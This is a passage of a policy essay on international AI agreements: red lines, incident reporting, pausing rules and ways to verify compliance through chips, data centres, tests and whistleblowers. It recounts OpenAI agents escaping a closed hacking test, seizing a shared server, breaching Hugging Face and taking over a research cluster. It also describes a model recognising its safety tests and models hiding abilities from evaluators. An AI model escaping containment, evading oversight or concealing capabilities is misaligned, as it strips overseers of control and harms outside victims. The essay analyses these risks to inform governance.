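- No model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did not do this. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that their parameters stayed on OpenAI's own machines, so the company could still switch them off.
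- No AI system develops its successor without people who can understand and halt the process. This is the hardest to define. One workable version is that a new training run needs approval based on tests by outsiders.

Developers don't know how to guarantee that no agent will ever cross a line, so if they promised this, they might break the promise without meaning to. It makes more sense to require them to report and stop when an agent crosses a line, and to treat a failure to do so as the breach of the agreement.

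### Incident reports and an emergency contact

In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They want the registry to become public eventually, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. They also want frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the call, compares the proposal to independent air accident investigations, which let a whole industry learn from one company's mistake (UA.News, *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*).

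The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI. The Act may be enough for developers that answer to European regulators, but a developer elsewhere can test a dangerous model without selling anything in Europe.

Companies will report honestly only if concealment costs them more. Let *C* be what a report costs a developer, for example in lost weeks of training. Let *d* be the chance that someone discovers a concealed incident, and *P* the extra penalty for having concealed it. If discovery also brings all the costs of a report, then concealment costs d × (C + P) on average. A developer that cares only about money will report when

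P > C × (1 − d) / d

If *d* is 20 percent, the penalty must be more than four times the cost of a report. For a report that costs $10 million, a penalty of just over $40 million is enough. If the agreement also fined the developer $100 million for the incident itself, reporting would cost $110 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $440 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be enough only if a report cost less than $250,000, and a paused training run costs far more. The numbers are invented, but the example is a good argument against fining a developer for an incident that it reports promptly, though the incident's victims could still sue.

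Emergencies need a faster reporting route. In 1986 the Soviet government did not announce the Chernobyl accident for about two days, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation first. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could affect them. Hugging Face was in roughly Sweden's position in July 2026, when it detected the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

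UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* reports that both governments have confirmed their new AI hotline. To be useful, the hotline needs technical staff at all hours who can say which machines an attack is coming from, how to recognise it and who is trying to stop it. The other side will also want proof that nobody ordered the attack, because a government could pass off deliberate hacking as an accident. The parties should therefore promise to preserve records and share enough of them to support a claim that an attack was accidental.

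### When development must slow or stop

Under the narrowest rule, once a red line is crossed, the developer stops the model and similar activities until it knows the cause and an outside evaluator accepts the repair. The burden would be small, since the rule affects one company for days or weeks.

A rule that takes effect only after an incident might come too late for a much more capable system, so the agreement also needs a limit that applies beforehand. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but with no common benchmark. A company can also change its own threshold. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a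 high-risk system without similar safeguards. A common threshold would remove the reason for that exception.

The parties also have to decide what happens when tests are inconclusive. Rodriguez reports that testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether its Astra model was safe, partly because it recognised about half the tests, and that the company released it anyway. One rule would let a developer keep using a model with inconclusive results under tight restrictions, but not release it or use it to build a more capable one until the evaluators could reach a judgement. This would be more practical than treating every doubt as a failure, which would stop almost all development because no test of a frontier model is conclusive.

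In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests legislating a limit of this kind. He wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators who work inside each company. A government would still have to decide what to measure. It could limit how much the largest training runs grow each year, which is easier to measure, but better algorithms would let companies get around the limit. Or it could limit how much of its research a company may hand over to AI, which addresses the danger more directly, but companies could relabel the work.

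### The Hugging Face attack under a minimal agreement

If such an agreement had been in force in May 2026, with deadlines like California's, a developer would have had 15 days to tell its own government about an escape from a test's limits, and the government would have passed the report to an international registry. If an agent had reached an outside party's systems, the developer and the victim would each have had to report it within 24 hours of noticing. After any escape, the developer would have had to pause that kind of test until an outside evaluator agreed that it could resume.

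| Date | What someone noticed | Who would have known, and when | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents had reached the internet from a closed test | The evaluator at once; the US government and the registry by about 10 June | Close the route through the shared server; ask other developers to check theirs |
| 26–27 June | Agents controlled the server and had a message board | The evaluator at once; the government and the registry by 11 or 12 July | Keep the tests paused |
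| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | The government and the registry by about 14 July | Ask every developer running hacking tests to check its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face and the other affected services by 21 July | Replace credentials and look for further damage |

The pause would have mattered most. The report on the June escape would have been due on 11 or 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. But under the pause, on-call staff could not have let the test continue on their own judgement, and OpenAI could not have restarted it on 7 July without the evaluator. If OpenAI had paused in May and repaired the server then, there might have been no message board in June.

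If all of that had failed, Hugging Face's report would have been the next chance. An alert on 14 July would have let OpenAI compare its own tests with the attack about six days before it found the stolen credentials. OpenAI could then have switched the agents off at once, cutting short their takeover of its research cluster.

Other governments would have read about the attack in the registry. The emergency contact would have been for victims abroad, such as the Australian government, which waited months to hear about a different break-in. China's government would not have received a call in July, because none of the known victims was Chinese.

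This replay favours the agreement because it assumes that the staff who noticed something in May recognised it as an escape. Staff can only report what they notice, and OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitor on these tests, so the agreement would also have to require monitoring. Even so, the replay is consistent with Casper and Mindermann's report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. But if a much more capable swarm copied itself elsewhere before anyone noticed, the evaluator could no longer stop it with a pause.

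### Two countries or all of them?

The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, and their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models (UN News, 2026). Including the European Union in an agreement would add about 5 percentage points of computing power, and including the rest of the world another 5. According to Reed, Irving thinks that fewer than ten company chiefs and political leaders could substantially slow frontier AI.

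The promise to slow or stop could start with just the United States and China, but it would not work without both. An agreement without the United States would cover at most a quarter of the computing power. The other countries would still cover 85 percent if China stayed out, but American leaders would cite China as the reason not to sign.

Reporting is different because the victims may be anywhere. An agent that escapes in California can break into a bank in Kenya as easily as a bank in China. A registry becomes more useful with every country that joins, and joining requires little of most countries.

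Another question is who gets to decide. Many developing countries depend on technologies that they cannot "build, inspect, audit or adapt" to their own societies, as a second UN News report (2026) puts it. If only the United States and China made the agreement, these countries would bear part of the risk of a catastrophe and part of the harm from delay, such as a later cure for malaria, without a vote on either. The two powers might also choose rules that keep everyone else permanently behind. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that even the UN's approach strengthens the concentration of AI that it warns about.

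The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward precedent for an AI agreement. Five countries kept their bombs, and the others gave up the right to build them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The treaty has slowed the spread of weapons, but many members think the five never kept their side of the bargain. An AI agreement with two classes of member would invite the same complaint. Its benefits should therefore arrive early, and poorer countries should be able to enforce them. Examples include rights to prompt warnings, to help after an attack, and to safety tests in their own languages.

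In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) argues that the pace of frontier AI should be set by a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. This would give ordinary people a voice that neither diplomats nor chief executives provide. But the assembly would have no power over a laboratory unless the laboratory's host government agreed to follow its decisions, so it could advise on limits more easily than it could impose them.

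Negotiating with all 193 UN members from the start would be fairer but probably much too slow. The approach used for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a possible compromise. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it in less than two weeks, then opened it to all countries, and more than 100 joined. France and China refused, and tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere for years afterwards. For AI, the two leading powers could settle the stopping rule first, while all the members vote on the registry and on later changes to the red lines.

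### The proposals compared

Several proposals cover parts of such an agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. Gordon Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, calls for the companies to act first. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps, the first of which is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

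| Proposal | What it demands | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus (2026) | Shared research priorities and information, with no limits on development | Rivals lose little by sharing safety research |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Governments can agree on the lines quickly |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (Beijing, 2024) | Five specific red lines | People can tell when a system is near one |
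| Amodei's plan | Evaluators inside companies, then limits among democracies, then coordination with other countries | Democracies can slow down and keep their lead |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for slowing down later | Someone will use them in time |
| Kokotajlo's plan | A US–China deal that prevents a rapid intelligence explosion, with open research | Both powers will give up secrecy |
| Christiano's third lecture | A slowdown now, shared safety standards and international coordination | Time gained now is worth more than time gained later |
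| Goldstein's coalition | Common tests, reporting and security rules among companies | Companies will restrain themselves |
| Miotti's treaty | A worldwide ban on superintelligence | The chip supply stays narrow enough to control |

The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its scientists agree on what to study, but research does not make anyone use the results. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge this and call for stronger incentives and accountability for developers. The Global Call demands enforcement, but its deadline is less than a month away and governments have not agreed on any red lines. The Beijing scientists chose red lines, but used words such as "serious" and "undue", which lawyers for a company or a country could argue about for years.

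Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not have to agree on when to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this a strength, since people can support preparing to slow down without thinking that the time has come. But it also means that readers can infer little from the signatures about what would happen next. One signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he believes a plan is better than panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

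Goldstein's coalition would share test methods and reporting rules, and pay for an independent research centre staffed by the world's best AI scientists. He calls the idea "decidedly a long shot". Competition is the obvious problem, because each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to take its customers and researchers. Antitrust law would also obstruct any joint limit on development. The coalition could still prepare common tests that governments later make compulsory.

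Amodei's rivals Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed his plan, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The main objection is that China has little reason to accept a slowdown designed to keep it in second place. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing while restricting its access to advanced chips and preventing it from overtaking the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Trump also rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The plan's first two steps don't need China's consent, but they would not relieve American fears of being overtaken.

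Kokotajlo would deal with that distrust through openness. Under his plan, the two powers would forbid rapid progress driven by automated research, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years, according to 80,000 Hours. He also wants "total research transparency", in effect a public record of who is training what. Nobody could then build a secret lead, and outsiders could find faults that a company had missed. But published methods would help every developer with enough chips, including those outside the deal. Christiano worries about theft for the same reason. Publishing the purpose, size and safety results of each training run, but not the methods, would keep much of the benefit at less risk.

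Christiano wants developers to slow down now so that they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more when it matters most. Laws, evaluators and hotlines take time to set up, and a country that waits until models are more dangerous may be unable to slow down then. A critic could object that a leading company or country can only slow down so much before it loses its lead, and that a month of caution will do more good when the models are more dangerous. The Korea Times article also puts the slowdown first, to allow time to build checks against secret development. A rival may refuse to slow down before those checks exist, so the first step would have to be small enough for each side to accept the risk that the other cheats.

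Miotti's treaty would go furthest. In Persuasion, he proposes that each member ban superintelligence at home, and that members use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone else who tries to build it. In 2025, supporters of a ban ranged from Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Amodei objects that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Miotti's treaty is meant to bind those states too, so the stronger objection is about enforcement. Other countries could pressure a small country that broke the ban, but a ban would depend on the US government wanting it, because they have little to threaten the United States with while it holds three quarters of the leading computing power.

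## How could countries check that others keep an agreement?

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's decision to delay training its next frontier model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training begins. Shareholders may at least be able to sue over a false statement in the company's prospectus. China's government could not, and it would want much better evidence before holding back its own companies.

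*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the AI computing a country declares is what the country says it is, and find out whether the country is doing more in secret. They can check declarations in buildings they already know about, but looking for secret work could mean searching the whole country.

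| Evidence | What it reveals | What it misses | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their sales | Who has bought how much computing power | What the chips are doing; smuggled chips | Partly |
| Data centres and their power use | Large sites | Small sites; what a site is for | Yes, for large sites that nobody is hiding |
| Amount and kind of computation | Whether a training run matches its declaration | Work on undeclared chips | Only crudely, with inspectors on site |
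| Test results | Abilities that a model is not supposed to have | Abilities that a model hides; secret models | Partly |
| Staff testimony | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Yes, but its success rate is unknown |
| Public traces of incidents | Agents misbehaving in the outside world | Anything that stays inside a company | Partly, and often late |

### Chips and data centres

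AI chips are fairly easy to count at the factory because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the supply depends on TSMC, ASML and just three makers of high-bandwidth memory. The paper cites Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, 15.7 million of which researchers can trace to an owner. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, but around a million may remain unaccounted for.

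Inspectors also have to know where chips go after the sale. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the men allegedly fooled an inspection by setting out dummy servers with the right labels and serial-number stickers, while one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should check that the machines work instead of just reading the labels.

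A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The system would reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

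For those, an exporter could ask a customer to send back particular chips at short notice. If the customer has secretly passed on a tenth of its chips, a request for 20 chosen at random has an 88 percent chance of including at least one it no longer has. If it has passed on only 1 percent, the chance is 18 percent. Avellar and Grunewald think both methods could be running within about a year. Because the US export agency is short of money and its technology is outdated, Avellar and Grunewald would give much of the work to accredited private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet.

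Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts, and removing that much heat takes cooling towers or other large machinery. The chips need only about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower, so the site stands out in satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for spotting data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four sites below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a data centre with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

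Electricity records have a similar weakness, since even a steady load of 10 megawatts might belong to a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out 10,000 to 100,000 hidden chips if a government conceals a site, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their figures rest on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, the search would be much smaller, because they would have to look only for chips that existed before the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends tracking chips over hunting for rogue data centres.

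### What the chips are doing

The same chips can run an existing model for customers or train a new one. To tell the difference, inspectors could have a developer save a record of its training run at intervals. They would then pick a stretch at random, repeat it on a small cluster that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. Inspectors could also use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the site used. Baker and colleagues expect methods like these to work eventually, but say that a determined government could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

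Some of the tools for checking already exist. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Tamper-resistant meters inside the chips would be more precise, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely.

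Until better methods are available, countries could use a crude but reliable one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would station inspectors at large data centres and have operators switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. An idle data centre loses a great deal of money, so operators would have a strong reason to help develop a better method.

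### Tests, witnesses and public traces

A high test score is good evidence that a developer has broken a limit on capability, but a low score is weaker evidence of compliance, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats an unexplained gain in test results as a reason to investigate, partly because today's tests are unreliable when models recognise that they are being tested. Inspectors could reduce this problem by training a copy of the model to do its best on the test, and by comparing the model's scores with records of its ordinary use. Neither step would help if the developer withheld its best model.

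Whistleblowers can reveal what a developer hides. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests a similar scheme for AI that would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. If each of 200 employees independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one does so is 87 percent. With 20 employees, it is 18 percent. A police state could considerably lower each person's chance of reporting. Automated research would also weaken whistleblowing in every country, because a company whose AI agents do most of the work needs fewer people who could talk.

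Public traces are more useful for finding accidents than for finding secret projects. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of trace, including conversations that users post online and signs that a system has copied itself to new servers. One project that collects such conversations has documented hundreds of incidents. Bollinger and colleagues also recommend watching traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, since most agents have to connect to one of them to do difficult reasoning. They conclude that open sources can add to other evidence but cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

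### How likely does detection have to be?

Inspectors do not have to catch every violation. Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a country gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *P* if the others catch it. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth on average

(1 − d) × G − d × P

which is negative when

d > G / (G + P)

With a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds 40 percent.

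| Situation | G | P | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Twice the penalty | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Half the gain | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Cheating could bring a decisive lead | 36 | 6 | 86% |

Several imperfect methods together can reach a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation. If three independent methods each have a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49 percent. But the methods may not be independent, because one well-hidden site could escape detection by satellites, power records and inspections of declared data centres at once.

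The penalty has to be both large and believable. If the other parties respond to only half the violations they detect, and the violator keeps its gain the rest of the time, the chance of detection has to exceed 80 percent to deter cheating. Governments could make a response more likely by agreeing on it beforehand, so that nobody has to win a vote during a crisis. The obvious penalties are for the other parties to stop supplying chips and to resume their own development. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to withhold. Baker and colleagues note that if inspectors could verify how exported chips are used, American companies might be able to sell more of them. China would then gain from the agreement and have more to lose by breaking it.

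Early detection lowers the gain from cheating, because a country caught after a month has had less time to build a lead. Sharing the benefits of AI would also lower it, since a country that already gets new medicines or safety methods has less reason to cheat for them. The most worrying case is the last row of the table, where superintelligence is coming within reach. A country might then expect a secret project to put it beyond any punishment, and even very good inspection might not deter it. Governments therefore have a better chance of enforcing an agreement if they start well before that point.

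False alarms limit how severe an automatic penalty can be. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, one of which is breaking the agreement, with a method that flags 90 percent of sites that cheat and 5 percent of sites that comply. They will get about 50 false alarms and probably one real one. Inspectors should therefore investigate an alarm before anyone imposes a penalty. Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering checks in this way, with cheap location checks everywhere and visits where something looks wrong.

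### Why a limit on training compute is hard to check

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals to ban training above a fixed number of operations, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer. This is a serious problem for such proposals, because some of these models advanced the frontier and a ban above 10^26 would not have applied to them.

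In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that "most" doesn't rule out the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26. That is a fair caution, but a limit that covers only the largest models still misses a lot.

Governments could lower the limit. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators use 10^25, according to IT之家's Chinese report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. But a lower limit is easier to break in secret. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit, assuming each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

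| Hidden chips | How visible the site is | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Usually visible from space | 3 days | 4 weeks | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | Looks like an ordinary building | 4 weeks | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 9½ months | 8 years | 79 years |

If the limit on training compute were 10^26 operations, anyone secretly breaking it would need either a site that satellites would probably find or a very long training run. With a limit of 10^24, the hardware needed to break it could fit in a shipping container. Hidden sites would therefore become a bigger problem each time governments lowered the limit to keep up with better algorithms.

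A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small part. Ansari notes that BLOOM, an older model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory have passed as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each. Cloud companies could detect this by sharing records. Training across many small sites would be harder to stop. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models.

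Inspectors can still use a compute threshold to decide which training runs to look at first, but it is a poor definition of what is dangerous.

### Limits on capability or automated research

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would pause at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Kaplan welcomed the data that OpenAI published but objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

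| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. It might also have encouraged developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which carries a risk of reward hacking.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability scores taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors inside companies. Capability scores are closer to what people worry about, but by the time a test shows that a model is over the limit, the model already exists and someone could steal it.

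A limit on automated research would apply earlier, but the parties would have to agree on how to measure AI's share of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development and takes part in more than 90 percent. If a treaty allowed AI systems to do half of the work, Anthropic would be well under the limit by the first figure and far over it by the second.

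Computing power is easier to add up than contributions to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log everything its chips do, sort the work into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. A slowdown could then mean cutting the share of computing power used to make models more capable from 66 percent to 20 percent. Dean and Larsen say that companies could cheat their basic method, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 20 percent might be using 26. This would still be a large cut, so the method may be accurate enough to check a big slowdown but not a small one.

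Another option is a compulsory delay before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has set itself a 14-day delay and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Inspectors could check the dates in a company's logs, which makes this one of the simpler limits to verify. But Anthropic's rule exempts work on safety and security, and as Tech Trenches notes, the company decides what qualifies. Under a treaty, someone outside the company would need to decide which work is exempt.

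Research ideas are the hardest thing to control. Scher cites a study of two leading open-weight models, which found that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, so a secret team would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice. Scher guesses that criminalizing such research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but he calls the figure speculative.

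### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

People often propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Ansari finds real similarities. Enriched uranium and AI chips both have civilian and military uses, cost a lot to make and come from few plants, and inspectors can count both. A register of chips would work much like the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and controls on chipmaking machines resemble those on enrichment equipment.

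The most important difference is that inspectors learn less from counting chips than from measuring plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure stays fairly stable because it depends on physics, but the number of chips needed to make a dangerous model falls every year. Possessing chips is also weaker evidence of dangerous work, because a country with a million of them may be using them all to answer customers' questions. And chips give off no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them as they might detect plutonium.

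Nuclear-style accounting could cover the hardware that trains and runs AI models, but not the models themselves. A finished model is a file, so a thief can copy it without the owner losing it, and anyone with enough chips can run the copy. The file may take up terabytes, which gives a company some chance of noticing the theft, but no inspector can count the copies afterwards.

Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The draft treaty notes that governments already monitor many private businesses continuously, citing US food safety inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

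Trade secrets are a bigger difficulty, because the information that would prove what a company is training is often what its rivals most want to know. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report on the company's pace of development. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help others go faster. A company this careful with a small American non-profit that it invited in is unlikely to be more open with inspectors from China.

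Nuclear inspections can also miss violations. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites but missed a large secret programme, whose extent they discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider powers to visit undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting members request short-notice inspections anywhere in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested one. A right that governments are reluctant to use does little to deter violations, so an AI agreement might work better if it chose some surprise inspections at random.

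### Spying and the power of inspectors

Governments have good reason to suspect foreign inspectors. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An inspector inside an AI company might see methods worth billions of dollars, or security gaps that would help someone steal a model.

Scher describes an AI system that would read a company's code on the company's own machines and report to inspectors only whether it had found forbidden work. The inspectors would need to know that the system had checked all the code and that nobody had tricked it. They would also have to trust an AI system to report on the development of other AI systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI systems could not defeat.

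Inspectors could also gain too much power. Some designs would let an authority disable chips remotely if their owner broke the rules. A country that imports its chips would then depend on foreigners to keep its hospitals, banks and AI companies running. Ansari expects many governments to reject this, and suggests requiring several of them to approve any shutdown. Scher warns that governments could use some of his 28 methods, which include monitoring researchers' work devices, for political repression.

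Baker and colleagues would limit the danger by covering only projects that use thousands of chips for months. This protects universities and small companies, but it would leave out experiments on eight chips. Inspectors could find those only by closely watching people, possibly tens of thousands of researchers. A first agreement should probably exclude small experiments and focus on what people do with the results, since training a frontier model with a secret method still takes many chips.

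### What could start soon

Ansari estimates that the present concentration of chipmaking could erode by about 2032, or last until about 2036. Tamper-resistant meters would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread, so they might arrive too late even if work began now. Governments would have more time if they wrote requirements for new chips before they had a treaty.

In the meantime, people would do most of the checking, including the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each frontier company. They could test methods that an international inspectorate would need, such as confirming a model's training date without identifying the model. But a company can usually end access that it grants voluntarily. China could rely on the evaluators' findings only if they had a right of access that neither Anthropic nor the US government could withdraw, and American inspectors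 would need the same right in China.
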